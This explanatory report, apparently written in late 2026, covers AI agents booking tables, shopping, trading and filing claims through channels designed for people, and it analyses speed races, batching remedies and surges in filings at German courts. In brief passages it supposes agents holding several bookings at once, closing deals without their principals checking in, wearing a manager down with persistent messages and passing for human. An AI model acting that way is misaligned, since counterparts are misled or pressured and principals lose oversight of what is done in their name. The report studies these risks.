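# AI agents acting in environments and institutions built for human participants

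## What are AI agents doing in places built for people?

An AI agent is software that runs on a language model and uses tools to take actions, such as browsing websites, making payments and sending messages, with some freedom to choose its own steps. A chatbot leaves the acting to its user. It will draft an email, for example, while an agent can find the information it needs, write the email and send it (Bhatia, *I've been using an AI agent for a month*, 2026). Such agents became consumer products in the autumn of 2026. Meta announced Muse on 8 September (*Introducing Muse*, 2026), OpenAI released Dots later that month, and a startup called Instinct runs an invitation-only rival. All three do errands for their users, and much of that work passes through phone lines, web forms and inboxes designed for people.

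### A table for four

Suppose someone asks her agent to book a table for four on Friday evening. She is the agent's principal, the person or organisation it acts for. The restaurant is the counterpart, the person, business or other agent that the agent deals with. The agent reaches the restaurant through a channel, which is any route by which people deal with each other or with an institution. Most restaurants have more than one.

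The AI agent Muse can deal directly with the services of its commercial partners, which include the reservation platform OpenTable, according to Business Quarter's *AI agents complicate restaurant booking operations* (2026). On other sites, an agent may enter the way a customer does. Ortiz's *Dots opens up* (2026) reports that Dots can now sign in to websites with passwords its user has stored. The site's operator may take such a session for the customer's own or for a thief's. In October, for example, eBay locked an Instinct user out of his account after more than 20 listings appeared on it suspiciously fast, according to Gazetteer SF's *Thanks to AI assistants, the internet is starting to look like ‘complete anarchy’* (2026).

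If a restaurant's website shows no available table, an AI agent can phone instead. Instinct's agent has its own phone for this purpose (Constantin, 2026, *Instinct raised $1B at $10B for an AI agent that rings restaurants*). Dave Strauss, co-owner of the French restaurant Bouchon Racine in Britain, takes reservations by phone every day from 11am. *AI Booking Bots Are Flooding UK Restaurants* (Faisal, 2026) describes a call he took from a very realistic voice that seemed slightly off. When Strauss asked whether he was talking to a bot, it replied, "Yes this is an AI booking process." He argued with it and told it never to call again, but admitted that this was not very satisfying because it did not argue back.

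In the European Union, Strauss should not have had to ask. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers to ensure that people dealing directly with an AI system are told so at the start, unless it is obvious. Constantin notes that this duty covers a person who answers the phone as well as the customer, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. People can also mistake a human for an AI. Reuters found that Meta was testing the use of human contractors to make some of Muse's calls.

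Whether people know they are dealing with a machine matters because they treat machines differently. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) reviews a 2019 experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues that used a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating the other, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. Participants played against a person or a bot, and the researchers told them, sometimes falsely, which one it was. Bots were better than people at getting participants to cooperate, but they lost this advantage when participants were told they were playing a bot. A restaurant phone line is very different from a laboratory game, but the result suggests that an agent that says it is a machine may get less cooperation than one that passes for human.

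The next step is the booking terms. A restaurant has to match its tables to its staff and opening hours, and it loses money when diners cancel or don't show up. According to Business Quarter, operators therefore need to find out whether an outside system can communicate booking conditions accurately and handle later changes. If there is a no-show charge, the diner herself needs to know about it, and informing only her agent does not help much. The last step is payment, where the diner usually only has to approve the purchase. OpenAI's Wallet feature, for instance, completes a purchase inside ChatGPT once the user agrees to it.

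### A person, an institution, a rival

In the phone call to Strauss, an agent deals directly with a person. He can ask questions, lose his temper or hang up, and most of what goes wrong happens within one conversation.

An agent that deals with an institution faces rules, forms and a staff of fixed size. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes a dot that notices that a television its user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy and, once the user approves, starts a refund request. A clerk at the shop may see nothing odd about one such request, and any trouble would come from the number of them.

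Agents also compete with people for scarce goods, and a person who loses out may never deal with an agent. For example, a diner opens the booking page for a popular restaurant and finds that agents have already taken the tables. The diners and agents form a mixed population, a group that includes both people and AI agents. This problem predates Muse. In 2024, New York regulated services that use bots to book coveted tables, and Jackson (2026), in *Wait, Are Any of These AI Restaurant Reservation Apps Even Legal?*, asks how those rules apply to the new AI reservation apps. The booking platform Resy has banned bots outright.

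Distinguishing these situations matters because a remedy for one can be useless in another. For example, a rule that agents must announce themselves helps Strauss but not the diner who can't get a table.

### What the designers took for granted

The people who set up reservations lines and complaints inboxes relied on their users being human in at least five ways, though they never wrote that assumption down.

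- Acting takes time. A diner has to notice that a table has come free, make up her mind and click. Where an agent does all of that in a moment, it takes the table before any person has seen it.
- Asking takes effort. A complaint used to cost someone an evening, and that kept the pile small. Once the cost drops to almost nothing, requests outgrow the staff who handle them.
- One participant is one person. If a single principal can show up as twenty customers, a limit of one booking each stops limiting anything, and a count of customers stops counting people.
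- Participants know the unwritten rules. Few restaurants bother to state that you shouldn't hold three tables for the same night and choose between them later. An agent that works from the written terms alone will break rules like this one while complying with every line on the page.
- Participants have something to lose. A regular who fails to turn up risks some embarrassment and perhaps her next booking; the agent that rang Strauss lost nothing when he banished it, so refusal and a bad name deter much less.

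None of these held perfectly before. New York needed rules on booking bots two years before consumer agents arrived, and a business with a good lawyer could always send more letters than its opponent could easily answer. But scripts and lawyers took skill or money, which a free assistant on a phone doesn't require, so behaviour that a channel could handle from a few users may now come from many.

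### The case for agents

Economists use the term transaction costs for the trouble of finding someone to deal with, agreeing on terms and checking that the other side keeps to them. Bryan (2025), in *Agentic AI as a Social Phenomenon*, argues that agents can in principle search, negotiate and measure much faster than people, which directly reduces these costs. Lower transaction costs allow worthwhile deals that were previously too much trouble to arrange.

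In the television refund example, if the shop's policy covers the purchase, the buyer has a right to the $300 whether or not she has an agent. Without one, she has to watch the price, read the policy and write to the shop herself. Many people don't do this because they are busy, struggle with the language of the form, can't spend an hour on hold, or hate haggling so much that they pay the first price. The people who face more than a lack of time should gain the most from an agent, and the old channels served them worst. This is an inference from how agents help, since Bryan does not measure who benefits.

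It also gives us less reason to regret losing the second assumption on the list, that asking takes effort. That effort protects staff from being overwhelmed, partly by deterring people with good claims. An agent that removes it helps the claimant but also hurts the service. Anyone who proposes to restore it has to say which of the deterred claims they are willing to lose.

### Many users, few purchases

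By December 2026 many people had an agent. Weeks after Muse launched, The Information's *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* reported, from internal data, that more than 3 million people gave it at least one prompt a week. By 22 October more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). Sizov's Ukrainian-language *Muse AI already has more than 10 million users* (2026) reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said about a quarter of the people who had created a Muse used it daily. That would be around 2.5 million people. Muse reached Britain on 24 November. OpenAI opened Dots first to Pro subscribers and then, on 2 December, to subscribers on the cheaper Plus plan. For Instinct, the best available measure is its valuation. It raised $1 billion in September at a valuation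 of $10 billion, about four times the figure reported a month earlier.

These agents spend very little money. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the payment processor Stripe recorded about $20 million in orders placed by AI agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday. Stripe's total payments over the same days a year earlier were $40 billion, so the agents' orders equaled about one dollar in 2,000. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different years and cover only one company. Some agent purchases may bypass Stripe; Muse, for example, uses a connector from another firm, Plaid. Still, the agents' share would have to be 20 times larger to reach 1%.

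Stripe's head of economic research, Ernie Tedeschi, answered that this is "a three-month-old technology" and that the company is happy with its growth. Some figures support him. *AI Agents Had Their Biggest Shopping Day Ever on Black Friday* (Faisal, 2026) reports that agent spending that day was 95% higher than on the Friday before, and that a third of the people who shopped through an agent had never done so before. The share of first-time users is probably the better sign of how fast the habit is spreading. The 95% overstates it, because Black Friday lifts every kind of shopping.

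Surveys suggest that people are more willing to use AI for shopping help than to let it buy things for them. *What to know before using AI agents for Black Friday shopping* (Bisaha, 2026) cites a National Retail Federation figure that 59% of US shoppers planned to use AI for their shopping over the Black Friday weekend. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that 54% of adults have used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23% trust it to handle a transaction for them. Their caution looks reasonable given a Visa test in which 22 personal agents each made 15 trips to shop for a television, a laptop and a hair appliance. Only 57% of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion. Many agents misread what the shopper wanted or failed to ask an obvious question, such as whether the television had to work for games.

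There is much less evidence from the receiving side. Business Quarter points out that nobody has published industry-wide figures for the disruption in British restaurants, so the stories from owners like Strauss could describe a widespread nuisance or a few isolated incidents.

### Why letters are ahead of purchases

Written submissions have gone further than purchases, and Bryan's ranking of five hurdles to putting an agent to work suggests a reason. From easiest to hardest, the user must be able to explain the task, and the agent must actually attempt it. The plan must still work once others, including other agents, react to it. The agent must get the information and help it needs from people or other AI systems. Finally, partners, vendors, customers and regulators must permit it to act. Bryan regards only the first two hurdles as technical, and he expects the benefits of agents to trail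 their abilities, perhaps by many years. He compares this to farming after 1885. An electric lamp could replace a gas lamp as soon as the wires reached the village, but the tractor, which mattered far more, first needed new ploughs, bigger farms, grain silos and mechanics.

Agents in Visa's trial had trouble with the first step. A purchase also can't be completed unless the shop lets the agent in and a wallet and a bank honour the payment. A letter needs no such agreement, because an inbox accepts text from anyone, including text written by a machine. The sender doesn't even need an agent, since a chatbot can write the complaint and a person can send it. Bryan makes this point about workers, who can try a chatbot without changing anything in their firm. Extending it to complaints is an inference, but accounts from New York's restaurants fit it well. In the Hebrew report *Arguing over a meal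 that neither of them tasted* (Adelson, 2026), owners describe complaint letters that look like a lawyer's work and refund demands from customers who had eaten the whole meal. Some owners now use AI to contest the complaints. These are anecdotes from one trade in one city, but public bodies that take written claims also accept text from anyone, and they usually can't refuse to read it.

### Multi-agent risk as a research frame

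Much of the research on these problems starts from *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a February 2025 Cooperative AI Foundation report by Lewis Hammond and more than forty co-authors. Hammond and colleagues argue that developers test AI systems in isolation, although the systems will soon spend their time dealing with each other and with people, and that these interactions create dangers no single system poses alone. They sort the failures into three groups: miscoordination, where parties who share a goal fail to cooperate; conflict, where parties fail to cooperate because their goals differ; and collusion, where parties cooperate in ways nobody else wants, as sellers in a market might.

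They then name seven factors that can bring such failures about:

- private information that one party holds and another lacks;
- network effects, where a small change in who is connected to whom shifts the whole system;
- selection pressures that favour undesirable behaviour;
- feedback loops among agents that adapt to one another;
- difficulty in establishing trust, or commitments that someone turns to bad ends;
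- new goals or abilities that arise only in a collection of agents;
- security holes specific to systems of many agents.

At the time the authors thought that most of these dynamics had yet to appear.

The scheme fits the restaurant fairly easily. If Strauss and the diner both want the table filled, but information about the cancellation fee gets lost between him and her agent, that is miscoordination through private information. Two principals whose agents compete for the last table are in conflict. The television refunds fit less easily. A thousand buyers with honest claims can overwhelm a complaints desk even if none of their agents has adapted to, or encountered, any of the others. There may be nothing wrong with the agents or with what their principals want. The desk has too few people because someone staffed it for the number of customers who used to write in.

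## What happens when agents act faster than people can?

Agents can strain a channel through their speed as well as their numbers. An agent that books a restaurant table before any diner has seen that it is available benefits from a speed asymmetry, a lasting difference in how fast two kinds of participant can notice, decide and act.

An agent's speed can hurt the slower side in three ways, and the evidence for them is uneven. First, the agent can win races for scarce goods. Economists have measured such races in great detail on a stock exchange, though mostly between machines. Second, the agent can complete a deal before anyone has had time to check it or object. The evidence for this comes from exchange records, a famous crash and some simulations. Third, an agent that answers every message at once might wear a person down until they give in, but none of the studies below tests this.

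### Why any lead wins

Most channels that hand out something scarce use time priority, which means that whoever acts first is served first. This works tolerably well among people, because nobody is quickest every time and someone who badly wants a restaurant table can get up early to book it. But the size of the lead doesn't matter, so an agent that is half a second ahead gets the table as surely as one that is an hour ahead.

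Stock exchanges have the same problem at much higher speeds. An exchange keeps a list of standing offers to buy and sell. It takes the best price first and, when prices are equal, the earliest offer. Firms called market makers keep offers on the list so that others can trade at any moment. When news changes what a share is worth, those offers are briefly out of date, and a quick trader can buy at the old price and sell at the new one. Traders call this sniping, and economists call it latency arbitrage.

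Cramton, Budish and Shim, in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), blamed the design of the exchanges, which treat time as continuous and process requests one at a time. Even if every firm saw the news at the same instant and owned identical equipment, the exchange would have to process one message before the others, and its sender would take the whole profit. Firms therefore pay for microwave links, undersea cables and sites next to the exchange to gain millionths of a second. Market makers expect to lose some of these races and cover the loss by offering everyone slightly worse prices. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (2021), point out that the rules date from the days of human trading, and that computers follow the order of arrival far more strictly than people did.

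As a remedy, Cramton and colleagues proposed batching, in which an exchange collects all requests made within an interval of about a tenth of a second and treats them as simultaneous. At the end of each interval, the exchange would hold an auction with a single price for everybody, so firms would compete on the price they offer. Being a microsecond ahead would help only if the interval ended within that microsecond.

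### Batching a restaurant's tables

A restaurant could do the same with a lottery instead of the auction, collecting requests in one-minute batches and drawing lots at the end of each minute. Suppose a table comes free at a random moment. A person needs 10 seconds to notice, decide and click, and an agent needs 0.5, so the agent has a lead of 9.5 seconds.

The agent gets into an earlier batch than the person only if the table comes free with between 0.5 and 10 seconds of the minute left. With more time left, both requests go into the current batch, and with less, both go into the next one. The lead therefore matters in 9.5 seconds out of 60, or about 16% of cases. With ten-minute batches, it matters in 9.5 seconds out of 600, or 1.6%. In general, a lead of *d* seconds matters in about *d*/*T* of cases when each batch lasts *T* seconds, as long as *d* is smaller than *T*.

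In all other cases, the lottery decides. If one person and one agent want the table, the agent's overall chance of getting it is 100% under time priority, about 58% with one-minute batches and about 51% with ten-minute batches.

The interval has to be long enough for the slowest participants the restaurant wants to protect, and that depends much more on how often they check the page than on how fast they click. A batch of a tenth of a second protects trading firms from one another but would do nothing for someone who is 9.5 seconds behind. The 10 seconds in the example applies only if the diner is already looking at the page. If she checks it once an hour, she may be up to an hour late, and with ten-minute batches the agent would still get into an earlier batch about 92% of the time. One draw a day would cut that to about 2%.

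Scheduled releases are easier to handle. A restaurant that opens reservations at 11am could accept requests until 11:10 and then assign tables by lottery, so that a request sent at 11:09 would have the same chance as one sent at 11:00.

The main drawback is delay. With ten-minute batches a request waits five minutes on average, and with a daily draw it waits half a day. That is tolerable for someone planning a Friday dinner but not for someone already standing outside the restaurant. Diners who have to wait for an answer may also enter draws at several restaurants and cancel the tables they don't need.

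Batching also doesn't stop one principal from entering many times. If her agent submits 20 requests and another diner submits one, she has a 95% chance of winning the draw. Under time priority she needed only one fast request, so a lottery gives her a new reason to send the other 19. This matters less on an exchange, because a trader who bids for more shares may have to pay for them. A reservation is free, so the restaurant would need a deposit or a way to identify who is behind each request.

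### A race every minute

Finance has the longest record of machines and people sharing a market. People on trading floors and at desks still handled most transactions in the 1990s and early 2000s. According to Aquilina and colleagues, the move to electronic markets clearly made trading cheaper overall. Their study measures how much competition over speed reduces that saving.

Earlier researchers had struggled to do this because ordinary market records leave out failed attempts. If a firm tries to snipe an offer and arrives too late, nothing on the exchange's list changes. Aquilina and colleagues used a legal request to get the London Stock Exchange's full message traffic for the 350 largest British companies over nine weeks in autumn 2015. These messages included every failed attempt to buy, sell or cancel, so they could see who had taken part in each race and who had lost.

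Across all 350 companies, there were about 71,000 races a day, lasting 79 millionths of a second on average, according to NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*. Firms raced to trade shares in each of the 100 largest companies 537 times a day on average, or about once a minute. Most commonly, the winner beat the next firm by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. In about 4% of races, the winner's message reached the exchange slightly after the loser's, but small random delays in the exchange's computers reversed the order.

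Races accounted for about 22% of trading volume in the 100 largest companies, or 44% under the broadest definition Aquilina and colleagues tried. A typical race was worth only about £2, and the winner lost money in roughly a fifth of them, but the total across the world's stock markets was an estimated $5 billion a year. Six firms accounted for 82% of race wins and 87% of race losses, so they were largely racing each other. Firms outside the six had posted more than half of the offers that the racers took.

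Ordinary investors mostly don't enter these races, but they pay for them through slightly worse prices. Aquilina and colleagues put this cost at about 0.0053% of the amount traded, or 53 pence on a £10,000 trade. They estimated that a market design without latency arbitrage would cut the cost of immediate trades by 17%.

Speed can do more harm elsewhere than the 53 pence suggests. A slow investor still gets her shares at a slightly worse price, but a slow diner gets no table, because the restaurant doesn't raise the price until only one customer is left. As in trading, time priority should give the whole prize to whoever has a tiny lead, which creates an incentive to keep getting faster. The dominance of a few firms may carry over in a different form. Everyone who uses the same consumer agent is about equally fast, so the lasting advantage could belong to customers of the company with the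 fastest product.

### Too late to object

The London data also record people and firms trying to cancel offers too late. A market maker sees the news and tries to withdraw its old offer, but the exchange replies that someone has already taken it. The market maker in these races is usually a computer too, and a person in its place would have had no chance of cancelling in time.

The flash crash of 2010 showed the danger for a whole market. American share prices fell by about 9%, briefly erasing nearly $1 trillion, and recovered within the hour, according to Wang and Saxena (2026) in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*. A large automated sell order was under way, and as prices swung more wildly, there were fewer offers to buy the shares being sold.

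US exchanges later adopted a pause called Limit Up-Limit Down. In the version that Wang and Saxena modelled, a share can't trade more than 5% above or below its average price over the previous five minutes. If its price stays at that limit for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes. The pause gives people time to find out what is happening, and unlike batching, it doesn't delay trades on a quiet day. In a letter to the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission, Budish, Cramton and Shim argued that batching would also make small flash crashes less likely, because more offers would be available at each price. They added that continuous markets are implicitly designed as if computers were infinitely fast.

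An AI agent may act before even the person it represents has time to object. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, volunteers told the company's model, Claude, what they wanted to buy and sell and how they liked to negotiate, and agents then traded for them on Slack. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*, the agents haggled and closed deals without checking in, and the volunteers returned only to swap the goods. The volunteers had agreed to this, and the available account doesn't measure speed, so the project illustrates the problem more than it tests it. A final approval step, like the one in OpenAI's Wallet, would have let them object, but it would have made each deal wait for a person and would not have helped the other party.

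### Language models are slow traders

The fastest trading hardware can respond to market data in 13.9 billionths of a second, according to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a processor for language models. In a simulated trading benchmark that the paper cites, a language model of moderate size took between 0.71 and 1.30 seconds per decision, at least 50 million times as long. Its trading results improved as it got faster, even when the extra speed reduced its quality somewhat. A survey, *Agentic Trading* (2026), concludes that even lightweight language models, which need hundreds of milliseconds, are too slow for high-frequency trading.

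More elaborate systems are much slower. Wang and Saxena timed TradingAgents, a popular open-source system in which several language-model agents play the analysts, researchers and risk managers of a trading firm and debate each decision. The median run took more than 240 seconds in the fastest configuration, which used the smallest supported model and the shortest reasoning. They put the typical time at under a tenth of a second for ordinary algorithmic trading and about ten seconds even for trading styles that hold shares for days.

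So an AI agent can be faster than people and slower than older algorithms. Wang and Saxena give no timings for people, but a human committee that read the same reports and held the same debate would surely need more than four minutes. An agent that books a table has less to work out, but the half-second in the earlier example is still more realistic for a simple script than for a model that reasons about every page. If the agent needs 8 seconds and a person needs 10, the 2-second lead matters in only about 3% of cases with one-minute batches, and the agent gains more from watching constantly than from acting sooner.

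Even if each agent is slow, many agents acting together can trade faster than a market can absorb. The brokerage Robinhood reported that agents were already trading more than 150,000 accounts by September 2026. To study this risk, Wang and Saxena first asked three recent language models what they would do with 300 shares in various situations. After a fake headline about a fraud investigation, one model chose to sell in 77% of cases and the other two did so every time, and they almost always sold the whole holding.

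They then put hundreds of agents with these habits into a simulated market for one stock. Each agent made a decision every four minutes. When 100 agents followed the decisions of a DeepSeek model, the fake headline made the price fall by at least 5% in 2% of runs. The price fell that far in 92% of runs with 200 agents and in every run with 300. The agents were slow by the standards of finance, but all their orders arrived within four minutes, faster than bargain hunters could buy the shares.

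The agents deepened a crash more when they acted faster. The crash started elsewhere and lowered the price by 9.2% without them. With 400 of the DeepSeek agents, the price fell by 17.3% when they made decisions every 240 seconds and by 35.9% when they made them every 60 seconds.

The Limit Up-Limit Down pause did not start in any of 300 runs with the fake headline. Because the agents' orders came in over four minutes, the five-minute average fell along with the price, and the price never stayed at the limit long enough to trigger the pause. In the crash that began elsewhere, trading did pause, but the agents still deepened the fall from 9.2% to 12.9%. A simple rule outside the model kept that fall at 9.2% by freezing the agents' new orders for ten minutes after any unusually sharp one-minute fall, without waiting for a language model to respond. The rule also caused some false alarms. In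 an hour with no shock, it halted 400 DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average and 400 agents based on a Gemini model 2.4 times.

Stopping trading is safer than selling. When Wang and Saxena instead made each agent sell automatically once its losses reached 3%, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 shocks, because each round of sales pushed other agents past their own limits.

These results come from very simple agents in a market about as deep as that of a thinly traded share, so the exact number needed for a crash means little. The finding about the pause is more useful because it shows that a safeguard built around the pace of one kind of participant can miss problems that develop at a different pace. This should apply to a fraud check on a booking site as much as to an exchange.

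### The first offer wins

In the examples so far, the channel's rules reward speed. A buyer can also reward speed by accepting the first decent offer. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) found evidence that AI agents do this in *Magentic Marketplace*, a simulated market that Microsoft released with academic collaborators in October 2025.

Every participant in this market is an agent. Some represent customers who want a Mexican meal or a building contractor, and the others represent the businesses. A customer's agent can search for businesses, message them, receive offers and pay. The larger version of the market has 100 customers and 300 businesses, all invented. A customer might want a plate of crispy flautas at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. She gains from a purchase only if it includes everything she asked for. In that case, the order is valued at twice the average price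 of its items, and her gain is that value minus what she pays. Her agent doesn't know at the start which businesses qualify or what they charge.

Bansal and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, and three smaller open models. When a perfect search engine gave each agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini came very close to the best possible total for customers. With a more realistic search, all the commercial models still did better than picking the cheapest business that had the right items on its menu, because the agents could ask about things like parking.

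When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total gain fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (set to minimal reasoning) and 65.4% with Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many the search returned.

A separate test measured how the order in which offers arrived affected which business won. The first of three offers won between 60% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market, and the third rarely won. GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5 sometimes reached 100%. If order made no difference, each offer would have won about a third of the time. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for responding first, although the smallest gap was a factor of 4.5, when GPT-4.1 chose a contractor and the first offer won 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. Most of the stronger models could compare businesses in a list of search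 results without a similar bias, but they didn't wait for later offers to arrive.

If real agents behave this way, a business gains more by answering faster than by improving what it sells. Suppose a diner's agent writes to five restaurants. One has its own agent and answers within seconds. The owner of another is busy serving lunch and answers at three o'clock with a better table, but the diner's agent has already booked the first restaurant. This example extends the finding from agents to people, whom the experiment left out. The experiment also measured only the order of arrival, so it doesn't show how many seconds of lead a business needs. Nor does a high rate of choosing the first offer show how much customers lost. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the habit of taking the first offer helps to explain why more search results led to worse purchases, since an agent that contacts unsuitable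 businesses is more likely to get a poor offer first.

All these models are more than a year old, and nobody appears to have rerun the test with newer ones. The closest work from 2026 is on the order of options in a list. In *PriceBench*, Kireyev (2026) had 28 models choose between New York hotels and showed them each set of options in both orders. Five small models picked the first hotel 88% to 100% of the time regardless of what it offered, while the other 23 based their choices on the options enough to pass his test. In *Advertising to Agents* (2026), which gave agents a choice between two neutrally worded tools, OpenAI and DeepSeek models picked the first one 80% to 97% of the time, but Claude did so only 21% of the time. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) also reports that AI shoppers strongly prefer whatever comes first.

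In *Advertising to Agents*, order had the most influence when the listings gave the model no other basis for choosing, and a bias between two equally good options is fairly harmless. None of these studies settles whether a newer agent would wait for a better offer. In the simulated markets of *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026), the first offer pulled both sides' opening offers towards it, which gives sellers and buyers another reason to be quick.

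Training can probably reduce the habit of settling early. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) describes an agent selling to three buyers who all opened with similar bids. Before training, it negotiated only with the buyer whose bid was slightly the highest and captured 1.5% of the available surplus, the total gain a trade creates for both sides. After training, it sounded out all three, found that another buyer could pay far more, and captured 84.7%. This agent was misled by a bid's size rather than its arrival time, but looking at the alternatives before committing is the remedy in both cases.

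A developer could also tell an agent to collect offers until a deadline and then compare them. This batches offers on the buyer's side, so the marketplace doesn't have to change. The principal waits longer, and a seller may withdraw a good offer in the meantime.

### Wearing a counterpart down

An agent may also gain from speed when there is no race. Suppose it is arguing with a restaurant manager by email about a lost deposit. It answers each message within seconds, with almost no effort from its principal, while she has to read, think and type between her other tasks. After the twentieth message she may refund the money just to end the exchange, or agree to something she would have refused if she'd had an hour to consider it.

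An agent's speed may not matter much in itself. The manager can leave an email until the morning, however quickly it arrived. On the phone, both sides have to talk at the pace of human speech, and Strauss could have ended his call whenever he liked. The manager may tire because the agent will send a twenty-first message, in which case a slow agent would be just as effective. Researchers could separate the effects of speed and persistence by having an agent send the same replies after different delays. If people concede just as often when the agent takes a day to answer, slowing agents down won't help them, but limiting the number of messages might.

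## What happens when asking costs almost nothing?

An agent that can send a restaurant manager a twenty-first email with almost no effort can also write to an office that its principal would never have bothered before. The office struggles because more people write to it or because each of them writes more. Both happen because asking takes less effort, and how fast the agent writes hardly matters.

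### Effort as a hidden filter

Suppose someone may be owed a benefit of €500. To claim it, she has to spend an evening reading rules and filling in forms, and she would pay €60 to avoid that evening. Filing makes sense only if her chance of success times €500 is more than €60, so she files only if her chance is above 12%. If a chatbot does most of the reading and form-filling, and she would pay only €5 to avoid the rest, she files at any chance above 1%.

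The office now receives claims with a 1% to 12% chance of success, and most of them will fail. But the form isn't a €60 burden for everyone. A claimant who reads the language poorly may find it as off-putting as a €300 bill and apply only if her chance is above 60%. When her burden also drops to €5, the office starts to receive claims it should have been paying all along. How many of the new claims are good therefore depends on who was deterred by the paperwork.

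The cost can fall far below €5. In a hypothetical example from a Computer Weekly article, an agent appeals against a council tax band, which sets a British household's local tax. The appeal takes one click and costs about 12p. At that price, a £500 claim is worth filing even if its chance of success is one in 4,000.

### How an office falls behind

Suppose an office can clear 100 cases a week on average, and both the arrival of cases and the time each takes vary at random. If *a* cases arrive in an average week, the standard formula for a simple queue gives an average time from arrival to decision of 1/(100 − *a*) weeks. With 90 cases a week, that is a tenth of a week, or half a working day. With 98 cases, an increase of 9%, it is two and a half working days, which is five times as long.

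With 105 cases a week, the formula no longer applies, because the office receives five more cases than it clears each week and the backlog keeps growing. After a year, about 260 people are waiting. If arrivals then drop back to 98 a week, the office clears only two more cases than it receives each week, so it needs two and a half years to clear the backlog.

Longer requests can also make the office fall behind, even if the number of requests stays the same. If 95 cases arrive each week but each takes 10% more work than before, the office can clear only 91 of them.

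### Eighty-four surges

*Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) is the broadest search for such surges. It defines flooding as a surge in the volume or complexity of requests that is caused by AI agents and substantially strains the service. Flooding is quantitative when there are more requests and qualitative when each request is more complex. The distinction matters for remedies because limiting the number of requests does not make them shorter.

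Schmitz and colleagues searched 12 countries and 13 areas of government, from welfare benefits to planning consultations. A language model suggested 2,288 services that might be affected. Models then searched the web for evidence on nearly all of them and recommended which to keep, and Schmitz checked each recommendation himself. To enter the dataset, a case had to meet three criteria:

- AI could plausibly make this particular service cheaper to use, in a way the researchers could specify.
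- An official statement or another good source showed a matching change in demand. A rising line in the statistics was not enough.
- The government, or a reputable outside source, attributed the change to the public's use of AI.

Only 84 of the candidate cases (about 4%) passed, and they came from 11 jurisdictions. Government officials blamed AI in 58 of them (69%), and only outside sources did so in the other 26. Schmitz and colleagues classed 76 cases as qualitative flooding and 50 as quantitative, including 42 classed as both. Courts and legal services made up the largest group. Some letters to German courts ran to more than 4,000 pages.

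Very little of this involved autonomous agents. In 87% of cases, the surge came from language models that make legally fluent text easy to produce, and people nearly always handled the rest of the procedure themselves. Schmitz and colleagues count ordinary chatbots as agents because most can search the web. If an agent has to take the steps itself, as OpenAI's dot does when it starts a refund request, most of the 84 cases don't involve agents. They show what happens when writing a request becomes easy before filing one does. Some agent use may also have gone unnoticed, because an official can recognise a chatbot's prose in a long letter but can't tell whether a person or an agent filled in ten short boxes on a form.

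Schmitz and colleagues warn that their data can't show how common flooding is or how much of it AI causes. Only 25 cases include figures on volume, and some of those surges began before the release of ChatGPT in 2022. They argue that for any other explanation to be true, officials and experts in many countries must have made the same mistake independently. That argument is weaker than it looks, because the mistakes need not be independent. Officials in different countries read the same news about AI, and an office that has fallen behind may prefer to blame chatbots rather than its own staffing. The third criterion must also have excluded real cases in which nobody had publicly blamed AI.

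The paper sets out a risk matrix of 13 factors to help governments find their weak points. Some concern likelihood, including how capable and widely available agents are, how easily they can use the service's website, how much effort a request used to take, and how much money it can bring in. Others concern severity, such as whether the office can process standard cases automatically, whether the law requires it to answer everyone, and whether its budget depends on many entitled people never claiming. Schmitz and colleagues expect the greatest near-term risk in courts and tax offices, where a successful claim is valuable and difficulty used to keep people away. They built the matrix from theory and earlier surges and have not yet tested it on their own cases. They judge the strain so far to be moderate and think a collapse is unlikely.

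### Germany's social courts

German social courts hear disputes over welfare, pensions and health insurance. Schmitz and colleagues cite courts that reported a 55% rise in cases in 2025 and put most of it down to AI. Figures for whole states are much less dramatic. Justiz NRW's *Geschäftsentwicklung der Klagen vor den Sozialgerichten* (2026) gives these totals for North Rhine-Westphalia, the most populous state:

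| Year | New claims | Claims cleared | Pending at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 89,384 | 77,475 | 100,739 |
| 2024 | 60,671 | 66,029 | 81,219 |
| 2025 | 66,308 | 62,755 | 84,702 |

New claims rose by 9.3% in 2025 after six years of decline, but were still far below their level in 2018, before chatbots could write them. The courts also cleared 5% fewer claims than in 2024. If they had cleared as many, the backlog would barely have grown. Longer pleadings or a shortage of judges could explain the slowdown, but we can't distinguish between these explanations from the totals alone.

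The totals also leave out urgent applications, which jumped at the Duisburg court, especially in the second half of the year. In Sozialgericht Duisburg's *Pressebericht 2025* (2026), the court's president writes that much suggests AI was largely responsible. Even so, the court's average case took 13.65 months, down from 14.8. At Detmold, filings rose by 11%, but the backlog shrank because the court cleared more cases than it received, according to Sozialgericht Detmold's *Geschäftsentwicklung des Sozialgerichts Detmold im Jahr 2025*. The Berlin court took in 23,265 new cases, about 16% more than in 2024, but Sozialgerichtsbarkeit Brandenburg (2026) notes that the court's numbers had been rising for some time.

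The rise is real and widespread, but most of these courts have coped. They are more like the office at 98 cases a week than the one at 105.

### Going to court without a lawyer

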